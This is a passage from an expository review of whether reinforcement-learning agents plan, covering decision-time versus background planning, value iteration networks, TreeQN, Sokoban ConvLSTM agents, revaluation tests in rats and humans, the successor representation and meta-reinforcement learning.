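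The results were different with neural networks and some search. In Alver and Precup's experiments, modern decision-time planners matched or beat modern background planners, both when learning a task and when transferring to a new one. These experiments were small and illustrative, so they don't establish which kind of planner is better in general. The timing view doesn't depend on which performs better, because it is a claim about what an agent does when it acts.

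### Four kinds of agent

Whether training used a model and whether the agent searches at run time are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | Acts without search | Searches at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without a model** | The maze agent that learns a table of values; D4PG | Disputed: the recurrent Sokoban networks of Guez and colleagues |
| **Trained with a model** | Dyna; DreamerV3; Dreamer 4 | PlaNet; AlphaZero; MuZero |

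(Model-predictive control with hand-written equations has no place in the table, because it involves no training.)

The term "model-based" describes whether an agent uses a model, but whether the agent optimizes when it acts depends on whether it plans at that point. A deployed Dreamer agent may be a pure reflex policy like D4PG, although Dreamer's policy learned from imagined experience and D4PG's from real experience. An engineer can inspect MuZero's plans, but would find no record of rejected alternatives in such a Dreamer agent. The engineer could run Dreamer's world model forward to see what it predicts, but the agent did not use those predictions to choose its action.

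The upper right cell is disputed partly because definitions of planning differ. In reinforcement learning, decision-time planning usually means consulting an explicit world model, which excludes purely model-free agents from the cell. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops this requirement, so a network could count as planning if it predicts and evaluates the consequences of actions anywhere in its activations. Whether any network does this is then an empirical question. Adding search to a value function learned without a model would not fill the cell, because the search would need its own model, which would make the whole agent model-based.

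### Can a policy absorb its planner?

The lower left cell is less certain than it appears in the table. The timing view assumes that planning stops when the program stops calling the planner, but a network trained on a planner's results may have learned to do some planning itself.

How plausible this is depends on the task. A network that copies the look-ahead planner in the maze needs to learn only that left is better, and the copy contains the planner's conclusion but not its method. In Sokoban, a network has no single conclusion to copy because the levels are always new. A network that did as well as a planner there might be planning internally, but general patterns could also account for much of its performance, so doing as well would not prove that it plans.

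The objection is stronger for MuZero than for Dreamer 4. In MuZero, training the network to imitate the search affects every layer. In Dreamer 4, reinforcement learning changes only a small policy network, and any substantial planning would have to take place in the transformer, which learned to predict video and imitate players. Imitating people who plan might encourage some look-ahead in the transformer, but that is speculation.

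A defender of the timing view can reply that absorbed planning would be limited by the number of layers, which fixes how much a network can compute in one pass, while an explicit search like MuZero's can run more simulations. This is a good reply for feedforward networks but a weaker one for recurrent networks, which could continue planning while they act.

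## The view that "model-free" describes the training and not the network

If a network can learn to plan by imitating a planner, it might also learn to plan without a planner to imitate. Researchers who take this possibility seriously use "model-free" to describe only the training algorithm, which leaves open whether the trained network acts by reflex or by comparing predicted futures.

### What the policy-gradient update depends on

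The policy-gradient update does not depend on how the network arrived at its action. A table, a single layer of neurons and a network that simulates the maze internally could all give the same action probabilities, and a high return would make the action more likely in each of them. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Value Iteration Networks* that most leading training algorithms are "agnostic to the policy representation". These algorithms need only a differentiable policy, one for which a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the output.

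That calculation runs back through every internal step, so the update can improve a prediction that no one knows the network is making. Suppose a network has somehow begun to predict the reward behind each door of the two-room maze, and wrongly predicts 1 for the left room, where the exit gives 4. It rarely goes left, but when it does, the return is higher than expected, and the update makes going left more probable. Raising the internal prediction for the left room is one way to do that, so the update changes the weights behind it. The prediction improves because better predictions lead to better actions, but it may never settle at 4, since nothing in the training compares it with the true reward.

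The same reasoning suggests when planning might arise. Tamar and colleagues concede that a reactive policy could in principle learn the best response to every task, given a rich enough network and training data that covers every configuration. This is often impractical, so weights that compute an answer may achieve higher reward than weights that store one.

### Planning with a local rule

None of this matters unless an ordinary network is able to plan. A small case shows that it is. A corridor has five squares in a row, with the goal at the right-hand end. The goal's value stays at 1, the discount is 0.9, and every other square starts at 0. In each sweep, every square except the goal takes 0.9 times the value of its best neighbour:

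| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 3 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 4 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further sweeps change nothing. An agent anywhere in the corridor can now reach the goal by stepping to the neighbour with the higher value.

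This is value iteration, a classic planning algorithm. Its general form is

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big]$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The algorithm never lists action sequences one by one, but after four sweeps the number in each square is the discounted value of the best route of at most four moves.

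The rule is the same in every square and uses only the neighbours, so a convolutional layer can compute it by applying the same small filters at every position in the grid. Three filters are enough for the corridor. One multiplies the left neighbour's value by 0.9, another does the same for the right neighbour, and the third copies a map that has a 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The layer then keeps the largest of the three results in each square. A recurrent network that applies this layer once per tick completes one sweep per tick, and information about the goal travels one square further each time.

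The filters contain the model of the corridor. The filter for the action "right" reads the value of the square to the right, which amounts to predicting that this action moves the agent one square that way. Taking the maximum then compares the actions. *Reinforcement Learning via Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes the same correspondence between value iteration and the stages of a recurrent convolutional layer. So a network can contain a model and a planner even if a programmer would not label any of its components as either.

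### Networks with some of the planning built in

Tamar and colleagues deliberately built this computation into a network. In their value iteration network (VIN), the first layers turn an observation, such as a map with obstacles, into a grid of rewards. A convolutional layer then sweeps over the grid a fixed number of times. The network picks out the action values at the agent's current square, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities. The designers supplied the loop, the number of sweeps, the shape of the grid and how the result is read out, and left the rewards, the filters and the final layer to be found by training.

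The researchers trained VINs mainly by imitation of optimal paths on maps with random obstacles. On new maps of 28 by 28 squares, the VIN reached the goal 97% of the time and an ordinary convolutional network 74% of the time. With reinforcement learning on maps of 16 by 16, the success rates were 82.5% and 33.1%, respectively. The filters were the same in every square, so they could not represent that a wall blocks a move. Instead, the VIN learned strongly negative rewards at obstacles, which steered the planned routes past them.

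Tamar and colleagues describe the value iteration network (VIN) as a policy network that can be trained model-free, while Moerland and colleagues list it among implicit model-based methods. The two descriptions are compatible because "model-free" refers to how the network is trained and "model-based" refers to what it computes.

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) describes a network whose internal steps need not match real ones. The network repeatedly applies a learned function that takes an internal state and produces the next internal state, a reward and a discount, and then adds up the results into a value. It is trained only to make this total match the real outcome, so one internal step can cover several real moves. MuZero's hidden states later followed a similar principle. The predictron estimates values and does not choose actions. In one experiment it predicted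 the path that a fixed policy would take through a random maze, and its training examples showed only completed paths. The trained network nevertheless built its prediction piece by piece from the starting square, using fewer internal steps for easy paths than for complicated ones.

TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues gave as an example of a neural network that optimizes, brought back choice between actions. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*TreeQN and ATreeC*, 2017) designed it to expand every action sequence up to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, it predicts four next states and then sixteen more, estimates their values and passes these back up the tree. ATreeC turns the result into a policy and trains it with an actor-critic method. The designers specified the tree, its depth and the rule for combining values, while training determined what an internal state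 represents and what each action does to it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that TreeQN can be seen as a model-free method whose last layers are arranged as a tree. A network can have this structure without its branches representing real future states. The researchers tried to tie the tree more closely to the real environment with extra training signals. Training it to predict actual rewards improved performance, but training it to predict the network's own encoding of the actual next state did not. TreeQN and its actor-critic variant, ATreeC, both beat their ordinary counterparts at pushing boxes and at several Atari games, but the researchers left open how to extract reliably readable plans from them.

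Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead supplied a model and left open how the agent would use it. They first trained the model to predict the next screen and reward, then froze it and used it to generate one short imagined future for each available action. A recurrent network summarized each future for the policy, and training could make the summary depend on anything in that future.

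This agent solved 85% of Sokoban levels when it imagined futures five steps long, against less than 60% for a standard model-free agent. A control agent with the same architecture, whose "model" only returned the current screen, did far worse, so the gain came from the predictions and not just from extra computation. When given a poor model whose predictions had missing and duplicated objects, the agent still did about as well as before because it had learned how to interpret the model's predictions, while the performance of a simpler agent that scored each future by its predicted return collapsed.

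Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, built the most planning structure into the network. They kept the structure of Monte Carlo tree search and gave the network a perfect simulator of the game. The network learned which branches to explore, what to record at each position and how to combine the records. With 25 simulations per move, it solved 84% of Sokoban levels. With the same number of simulations, ordinary tree search solved about 30% using a learned value function, and about 65% when it also had a learned policy. MCTSnets learned by imitating the moves of a much longer search and used the simulator to choose their own moves, so they were not model-free in training or in acting.

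### Taking the structure away

The work described so far does not show whether the planning structure was necessary. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) noticed that a VIN is a recurrent convolutional network with an unusual update that takes the maximum over actions. They replaced that update with a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, a standard component that learns which stored numbers to keep and which to overwrite. The recurrent computation then no longer had to represent values or take a maximum over actions.

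In 15-by-15 mazes with moves in four directions, the altered network found shortest paths from 99.2% of squares at its best setting, and the VIN from 93.9%. Lee and colleagues had expected that the VIN's built-in structure might help when training examples were scarce, but the VIN fell further behind with fewer examples. They suggest that VINs may be hard to train, which could hide any benefit from the structure.

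In their 2019 Sokoban study, Guez and colleagues removed nearly all the built-in planning structure. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is a stack of convolutional LSTM layers that runs for several ticks per action. It has grid-shaped memory but no reward map, search tree or simulator, and they trained it with an ordinary actor-critic method. It outperformed VINs, ATreeC and imagination-augmented agents at Sokoban, though that alone doesn't prove that it plans.

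### Should a perfect imitator count as planning?

Guez and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of planning, which require an explicit model, concern the mechanism and not the foresight it produces. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly in a difficult domain. They chose to avoid definitions that depend on an agent's inner workings and to measure planning by behaviour.

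That is reasonable for predicting how well an agent will play familiar kinds of level, where the planner and the imitator are interchangeable. But the imitator matches the planner "almost perfectly" only over some range of situations, and outside that range Hubinger's reason for looking at structure applies again. There, an imitator that has compressed the planner's choices into rules could fail badly, while one that has learned the planner's procedure might still find good moves.

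The view that "model-free" describes training rules out only inferring an agent's mechanism from its training, so it doesn't require either answer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines the mechanism itself and finds plans inside a DRC agent that fit the paper's broader definition.

### How much a capable policy must contain

A stronger claim is that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model, however it was trained. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this idea for agents that accept many different goals, each a sequence of subgoals, and that achieve each goal nearly as often as the best possible agent would.

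The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose an attempt to open a sticky door succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent will make ten attempts. It can press button A and aim for at most six successes, or press button B and aim for more than six. More than six has a 65% chance, so a competent agent presses B. If the dividing line moves from six to seven, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, and the agent presses A. The switch shows that the success rate is close to 70%. Anyone who offers enough choices like these can recover the environment's probabilities without looking inside the agent.

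For a transition with true probability $p$, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle and $\delta$ is its shortfall compared with the best possible agent. With $p$ = 0.7, 100 subgoals and a shortfall of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

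Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true in the sense that the policy must contain the information needed for a model. However, as they acknowledge, their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. The theorem holds for any policy that performs well enough, including an impossibly large table that stored the right response to every goal and history. They also proved that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not contain a model. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a Sokoban agent, because such an agent pursues a single kind of goal.

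### From possible to learned

The corridor example proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. If the update doesn't depend on how a network chooses its actions, it doesn't favor planning over a shortcut that earns the same return, and the shortcut may be easier to find.

An ordinary network of the same depth as a value iteration network (VIN) could in principle perform the same computation, so Tamar and colleagues built a version of the VIN in which each sweep had its own weights. Its success rate on 16-by-16 maps was 95.6%, compared with 99.3% for the original. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the rates fell to 91.9% and 98.2%. Repeating the same weights makes an iterative procedure easier to learn, which is a reason to expect planning in recurrent networks sooner than in feedforward ones.

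Whether a network learns an algorithm or a shortcut can also depend on its training examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. A simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve this task exactly if no two connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers. Training on graphs within this limit led the network to the algorithm, while training on larger graphs pushed it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. This is a problem for the idea that planning emerges wherever it would be useful, since the harder examples encouraged the shortcut. Graph connectivity is not a reinforcement learning task, though, so the result is only suggestive for agents.

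Depth sets a further limit. In the corridor, a network that runs for two ticks cannot carry information about the goal to an agent in the first square. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) analyses this limit in general and sorts planning problems into three classes by how the required width and depth of a network grow with the number of objects and the length of the plan.

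Even a network with planning built in can fail in this way. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that value iteration networks never succeeded in mazes of 35 by 35 squares when the route was longer than 60 moves. Adding layers helps only if training can still adjust the early ones, and the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through a deep network. The researchers made the filters depend on the map and trained intermediate layers directly, choosing which ones by the known length of each route. The resulting network had 5,000 layers and handled routes of 1,800 moves. The researchers made these changes knowing that the network was supposed to plan, and ordinary model-free training does not use that knowledge.

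Memory also limits how a network can plan. One number per square is enough for finding a route, because only the agent's position changes. In Sokoban, the value of the agent's position also depends on where the boxes are, and a ten-by-ten grid of memory cannot hold a separate value for each of several hundred million arrangements. A network that plans in Sokoban must therefore use a method that needs less memory than value iteration over complete board positions.

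A recurrent network can run for more iterations than it did in training, which gives a rough test of whether it has learned a repeatable procedure. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) describes recurrent networks that learned to solve small mazes in 20 iterations. They solved about half of a set of larger mazes, and with five more iterations some of them solved more than 70%. A table of memorized answers would not improve with more iterations. But *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) varied the test mazes in ways other than size, and networks of this kind failed on several of these variations. The paper leaves open whether any of the networks had learned an algorithm. Training on more varied mazes removed some of the failures but did not make the networks better at extrapolating.

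## The view that behaviour after a change is the test

Researchers can test what a network has learned without examining its weights by running it on larger mazes than it trained on. Psychologists have long studied animals in this way, changing something in an animal's surroundings and watching what it does next. Their work led to a behavioural definition, under which an agent is model-based if it responds to a change as an agent with a model would, whatever happens inside it.

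### Rats in mazes and at levers

In Edward Tolman's experiment, three groups of rats explored a maze. One group always found food at the end and another never did. The third group wandered aimlessly and found no food for ten days, then began to find it on day 11. By the next day, according to an online psychology text from the University of Central Florida, these rats had caught up with the ones that had always found food. Tolman called this latent learning, and argued that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze before they had any use for it.

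A temporal-difference learner whose values start at zero would not do this. In a maze without rewards, its prediction errors would all be zero, so it would learn nothing from ten days of wandering. An agent that had recorded which passage leads where would only need to learn where the food is.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that these rats came to avoid them. In the final test, when pressing the lever produced nothing, the rats that now disliked the pellets pressed it less than the others. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so a learner that stored only how well pressing had worked in the past would have pressed it as often as the others.

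Rats don't always pass this test. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) summarizes later research in which animals responded to devaluation early in training but could stop doing so after a lot of practice. Psychologists call the early behaviour goal-directed and the later behaviour habitual. Many now identify these with model-based and model-free learning.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) offered an explanation for the shift. As Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) summarize it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, the brain has both kinds of system and relies more on whichever is less uncertain. This would explain the effect of practice, since stored values are slow to become accurate and a model is therefore the better guide at first. After long experience, planning is no longer worth the effort.

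### Revaluation in the two-room maze

The same test works in the two-room maze. Two trained agents, one with a table of values and one with a model, go left because the left exit gives a reward of 4 and the right exit gives 2. Someone then lowers the reward at the left exit to 1 and puts each agent in the left room several times, but never at the starting point.

The temporal-difference learner soon learns that leaving the left room is now worth only 1. But it updates its value for going left from the start only when it takes that action, so the value stays at 3.6, compared with 1.8 for going right. When it returns to the start, it goes left and gets a return of 0.9. The planner corrects one entry in its model, computes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for left and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for right, and goes right without having tried left from the start again.

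This test is called reward revaluation. It has to be based on the agent's first choice after the change, because a model-free learner adapts quickly. With a step size of 0.5, one walk to the left lowers the value of going left to 2.25 and a second lowers it to about 1.58, and from then on the agent goes right.

Dyna-Q, which uses its model only to improve stored values, can also pass. If it makes enough simulated updates after the visits to the left room, the simulated moves from the start state lower the value of going left towards 0.9. It then compares two stored values and turns right. The behavioural test therefore groups Dyna-Q with look-ahead planners, while the view based on when an agent plans separates them.

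*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) brought the test of behaviour after a change to artificial agents, in a form that applies "regardless of what the method does internally". Its ideal model-based agent can predict the result of any sequence of actions and always acts on its most recent model. An observer can distinguish this agent from others by how quickly a new observation changes its behaviour everywhere, including in states far from where it made the observation. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour.

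### The two-step task

A revaluation test yields only one informative choice, because the subject learns from whatever happens next. Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that in effect repeats the test on every trial. A person chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In either state the person makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn.

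Suppose a person chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in a reward. A planner raises its estimate of *b*, which is usually reached by choosing B. If both states were worth 0.5 and the win raises *b* to 0.6, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner switches to B.

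Researchers therefore look at how often the subject "stays", meaning that they repeat their first choice on the next trial:

| Previous trial | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stays more | Stays more |
| Rare transition, reward | Stays more | Stays less |
| Common transition, no reward | Stays less | Stays less |
| Rare transition, no reward | Stays less | Stays more |

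Seventeen people each did 201 trials, and their choices showed both patterns. They stayed more often after a reward, as the model-free learner does, but the effect of the reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices and found a median weight of 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. People varied a lot, with a clear model-free effect in 14 of them and a clear model-based effect in 10. A more recent study, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, also found a mixture.

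Daw and colleagues also scanned participants' brains and found that signals in the ventral striatum, a region whose activity researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based values. One possible explanation they gave is that the brain uses model-based predictions to train a model-free actor, which memorizes a planner's recommendations and can later follow them without planning. Dyna trains its model-free learner in a similar way.

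Planning brings subjects little extra reward in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the best planner on 55.7%, against 50% for choosing at random. The simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage for planning. This is a minor problem with human subjects, because experimenters explain the task's structure to them beforehand. It matters more for animals and for networks that learn only from reward, because training does not favour a planner that earns no more reward than a model-free learner.

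### Passing the test without looking ahead

An agent can pass a reward revaluation test without planning at all. Peter Dayan showed how in 1993 with the successor representation, a stored prediction of which states the agent will visit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition as

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

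where $I$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. $M(s,s')$ is thus the number of visits to $s'$ that the agent can expect after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward available there and adds up the results:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The agent can learn $M$ by temporal-difference updates, with visits in place of rewards.

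In the maze, the agent has stored that going left leads to 0.9 discounted visits to the left room, and going right to 0.9 visits to the right room. When the reward at the left exit drops to 1, the agent learns this by visiting the left room. At the start of the maze, it then computes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for left and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for right, and turns right. It makes the same choice as the planner, but uses stored predictions instead of working out where its actions lead.

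The shortcut fails when routes change instead of rewards. Suppose each room opens onto a hall, and the left room's hall holds a reward of 4 and the right room's hall a reward of 2. The agent learns that going left leads to 0.81 discounted visits to the hall with 4, so left is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 and right is worth 1.62. Someone then swaps the passages, so that the left room opens onto the hall with 2, and lets the agent explore from each room but not from the start. A planner combines "left leads to the left room" with "the left room now leads to 2" and turns right. The agent that relies on stored predictions goes left, because its prediction for the start was not updated after the swap.

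One reply to the objection is to change transitions as well as rewards. In one experiment, 58 people played a series of short games with both kinds of change. They adapted to both, but they adapted better to changed rewards and took longer to answer after changed transitions. A mixture of a planner and a successor representation could reproduce this pattern, but neither part could do so alone. People might simply learn about rewards faster than about routes, so a second experiment included a condition in which a large new reward appeared in a place that had not been worth visiting. Only a reward had changed, but the best route from the start now ended somewhere new, and people had about as much trouble as when the transitions changed.

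The successor representation also passes ordinary devaluation tests and shows the model-based pattern in the two-step task, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies it to latent learning. Most of the classic results therefore show that an animal stores something about where its actions lead, which a model-free value does not include, but they don't show that the animal searches through possible actions. The successor representation could be called a model because it predicts future states, but it predicts them for the agent's old way of behaving, and using those predictions takes one weighted sum per option, without comparing sequences of actions.

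### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues found another problem. They simplified the two-step task to make planning more worthwhile. In their version, the usual transition happened 80% of the time and there was no second choice. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. A planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%.

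In this version, even the simple model-free learner showed the planner's pattern of staying and switching, although its updates ignored transitions. When the learner already strongly preferred the better option, it was more likely to choose it, and that choice more often led to a common transition and a reward. The learner then tended to repeat the choice because its preference was already strong, not because it had taken the transition into account. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice had been correct removed the effect.

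Two more elaborate learners were harder to detect. One of them treats the result of the last trial as a cue. After a reward in *a* it chooses A, after a reward in *b* it chooses B, and after no reward it makes the opposite choice. It can learn these four responses by ordinary model-free updates, and after that its values no longer need to change. An analysis that goes back several trials distinguishes it from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's values reflect a longer history.

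The other learner keeps a running estimate of which state is currently the good one and responds to each estimate in a fixed way. This "latent-state" agent won about as often as the planner and looked very similar in every regression. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting complete models of both to the simulated choices and comparing the fits. The agent does some computation at run time, updating its belief after every trial, but it never evaluates an action by predicting where it will lead.

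Reversing the transitions too can rule out these habits. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version of the task in which option A sometimes switches from usually leading to *a* to usually leading to *b*. After that switch, the rule "after a reward in *a*, choose A" usually leads away from the reward, but a planner that keeps track of the transitions can still choose the option more likely to reach it.

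This rules out the habits that Akam and colleagues described, but not every possible habit. Two reward patterns and two transition patterns make only four situations, and an agent that had learned to recognize all four could store a response to each. A habit stops being a plausible explanation when there are too many situations to store a response to each one.

### A frozen network that adapts

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task with a model-free actor-critic method. The network had 48 LSTM units, and at each step it received the current observation, its last action and the last reward. One of the two states gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of switching on each trial. After 10,000 training episodes of 100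 trials each, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

The frozen network repeated or switched its choices as a planner would, depending on the combination of reward and transition. It showed no sign of the model-free pattern that people also show. The reward prediction errors computed from its value estimates closely matched those of a model-based algorithm. The network's errors had essentially no relation to the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors didn't explain.

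This adaptation had to come from the recurrent activations, because the weights were frozen. The activations carried information about rewards from one trial to the next. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning, since one learning algorithm, which changes the weights, has produced another that runs in the activations.

The second algorithm can be quite different from the first. In another of their experiments, the training algorithm changed the weights with a step size of 0.00005, but the frozen network behaved as if it were learning with step sizes thousands of times larger, and these increased when the rewards became less stable. In a third experiment, the network had to find out which of two unfamiliar images gave a reward, and the images changed every six trials. After training, it needed only one trial with each new pair to find out.

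The model-based pattern alone doesn't show that the network plans. Wang and colleagues looked at the influence of earlier trials to rule out the habit based on the last trial, but that analysis cannot exclude the latent-state strategy. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained similar networks and compared their choices with several strategies. The planner and the latent-state strategy fitted best overall, but only the latent-state strategy agreed with the networks' choice probabilities trial by trial. The networks moved closer to that strategy with more training.

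Training would end up there because the transitions never change, so the same belief about which state is good always leads to the same answer. If the network is sure that the first state is the good one, the option that usually leads to it wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time and the other option wins 26%. The network does better to store this answer than to recalculate it, and at run time it only has to work out which state is currently good.

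### Adapting through activations and adapting through weights

Agents that take revaluation tests usually adapt by learning, unlike Wang and colleagues' network. In the two-room maze, the table of values plays the part of the weights. A frozen table cannot respond to the new reward, and the two walks correct the value of going left only if the training algorithm is still running. Dyna-Q also passes because training continues after the change. If someone froze it after its visits to the left room but before any simulated updates, it would go left.

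Tests for artificial agents usually allow further training after the change. For example, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) use a local-change test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They continue training after the reward changes and freeze the agent only to measure its performance. The result of such a test describes a learning method. It does not show whether the trained network would search for a better action with its weights fixed, and a network that did search could still fail the test.

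Even a pure planner can fail the test if its model is frozen. Suppose the maze agent can no longer change its four-entry model, and the reward at the left exit drops to 1. The agent still searches at the start, but with the old reward, so it computes 3.6 for left and goes the wrong way. It would count as habitual under the test, although it compares predicted outcomes before every move. To pass, it would need the new reward as an input, the way Wang and colleagues' network received its last reward.

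Animals are harder to classify because an experimenter cannot easily freeze a rat's synapses during a test. Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* gives this some support. Rats in that experiment learned a rule for how food runs out and returns, and recordings suggested that the rule had become part of how their prefrontal activity changed from moment to moment.

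A behavioural test of planning in a frozen network has to meet two conditions. The network must be able to observe what is new, since its weights can no longer change to learn it, and there must be too many possible situations for training to have stored a response to each. A new Sokoban level meets both conditions, because the whole layout is visible and the number of possible layouts is enormous.

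## Whether a model-free Sokoban agent behaves like a planner

Guez and colleagues tested their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents this way on Sokoban levels the agents had never seen. They expected any planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute, and they measured all three.

### How the network is built

The agent receives an image of the level, 80 pixels by 80. An encoder of two convolutional layers turns the image into a ten-by-ten grid with 32 numbers per square, so each square of the warehouse has its own place in the network. The core of the network keeps this layout. It consists of ConvLSTM layers, which store a memory of 32 numbers for every square and update it from the encoded image and the activations in the surrounding three-by-three patch. The update is

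$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot \tilde{c}, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

Here $c$ is the memory, $\tilde{c}$ is proposed new content between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ lie between 0 and 1, and the layer recomputes them each time. If a memory entry is 0.8 and the layer computes $f$ = 0.9, $i$ = 0.5 and a proposal of −0.6, the entry becomes 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42. With $f$ = 1 and $i$ = 0, it would stay at 0.8. The output $h$ is the part of the memory available to other layers.

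DRC(3,3) stacks three such layers, each with its own weights, and runs the stack for three ticks before every action. The top layer's output feeds the bottom layer at the next tick, so the network applies nine layers of computation before each move. Its memory carries over between moves, so it can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

Each layer passes information one square further, so information can travel nine squares per action. That is enough to cross the board in a straight line, but not to follow a winding corridor. The designers therefore added a shortcut called pool-and-inject, which takes the average and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, combines them, and copies the result to every square at the next tick. Agents without the shortcut learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. After the last tick, a small fully connected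 network takes the grid as input and produces the action probabilities and a value estimate.

Training used an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, V-trace. Two hundred copies of the agent played in parallel, and V-trace corrected for the slightly outdated weights that some of them used. The rewards were 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for each step. Each update backpropagated through 20 consecutive steps, so training could reinforce a computation that helped only several moves later.

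### New levels and extra boxes

Guez and colleagues trained several architectures on 900,000 levels and tested them on levels they had kept apart. The table gives the share of test levels solved:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | 21% | 84% |
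| Plain LSTM, three layers and three ticks | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

All three architectures with built-in planning structure performed worse than a plain convolutional network. The imagination-augmented agent had reached 90% in its original study, under somewhat different training, and a value iteration network assigns a single value to each square, which does not suit a task with movable boxes. The comparison is better evidence of those designs' weaknesses in Sokoban than of what the DRC computes.

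The ResNet, a deep convolutional network, is a more informative comparison. It has no memory, so it computes every move from scratch, yet it solved 24 out of 25 levels. Most of these levels evidently don't need a plan that develops from one move to the next.

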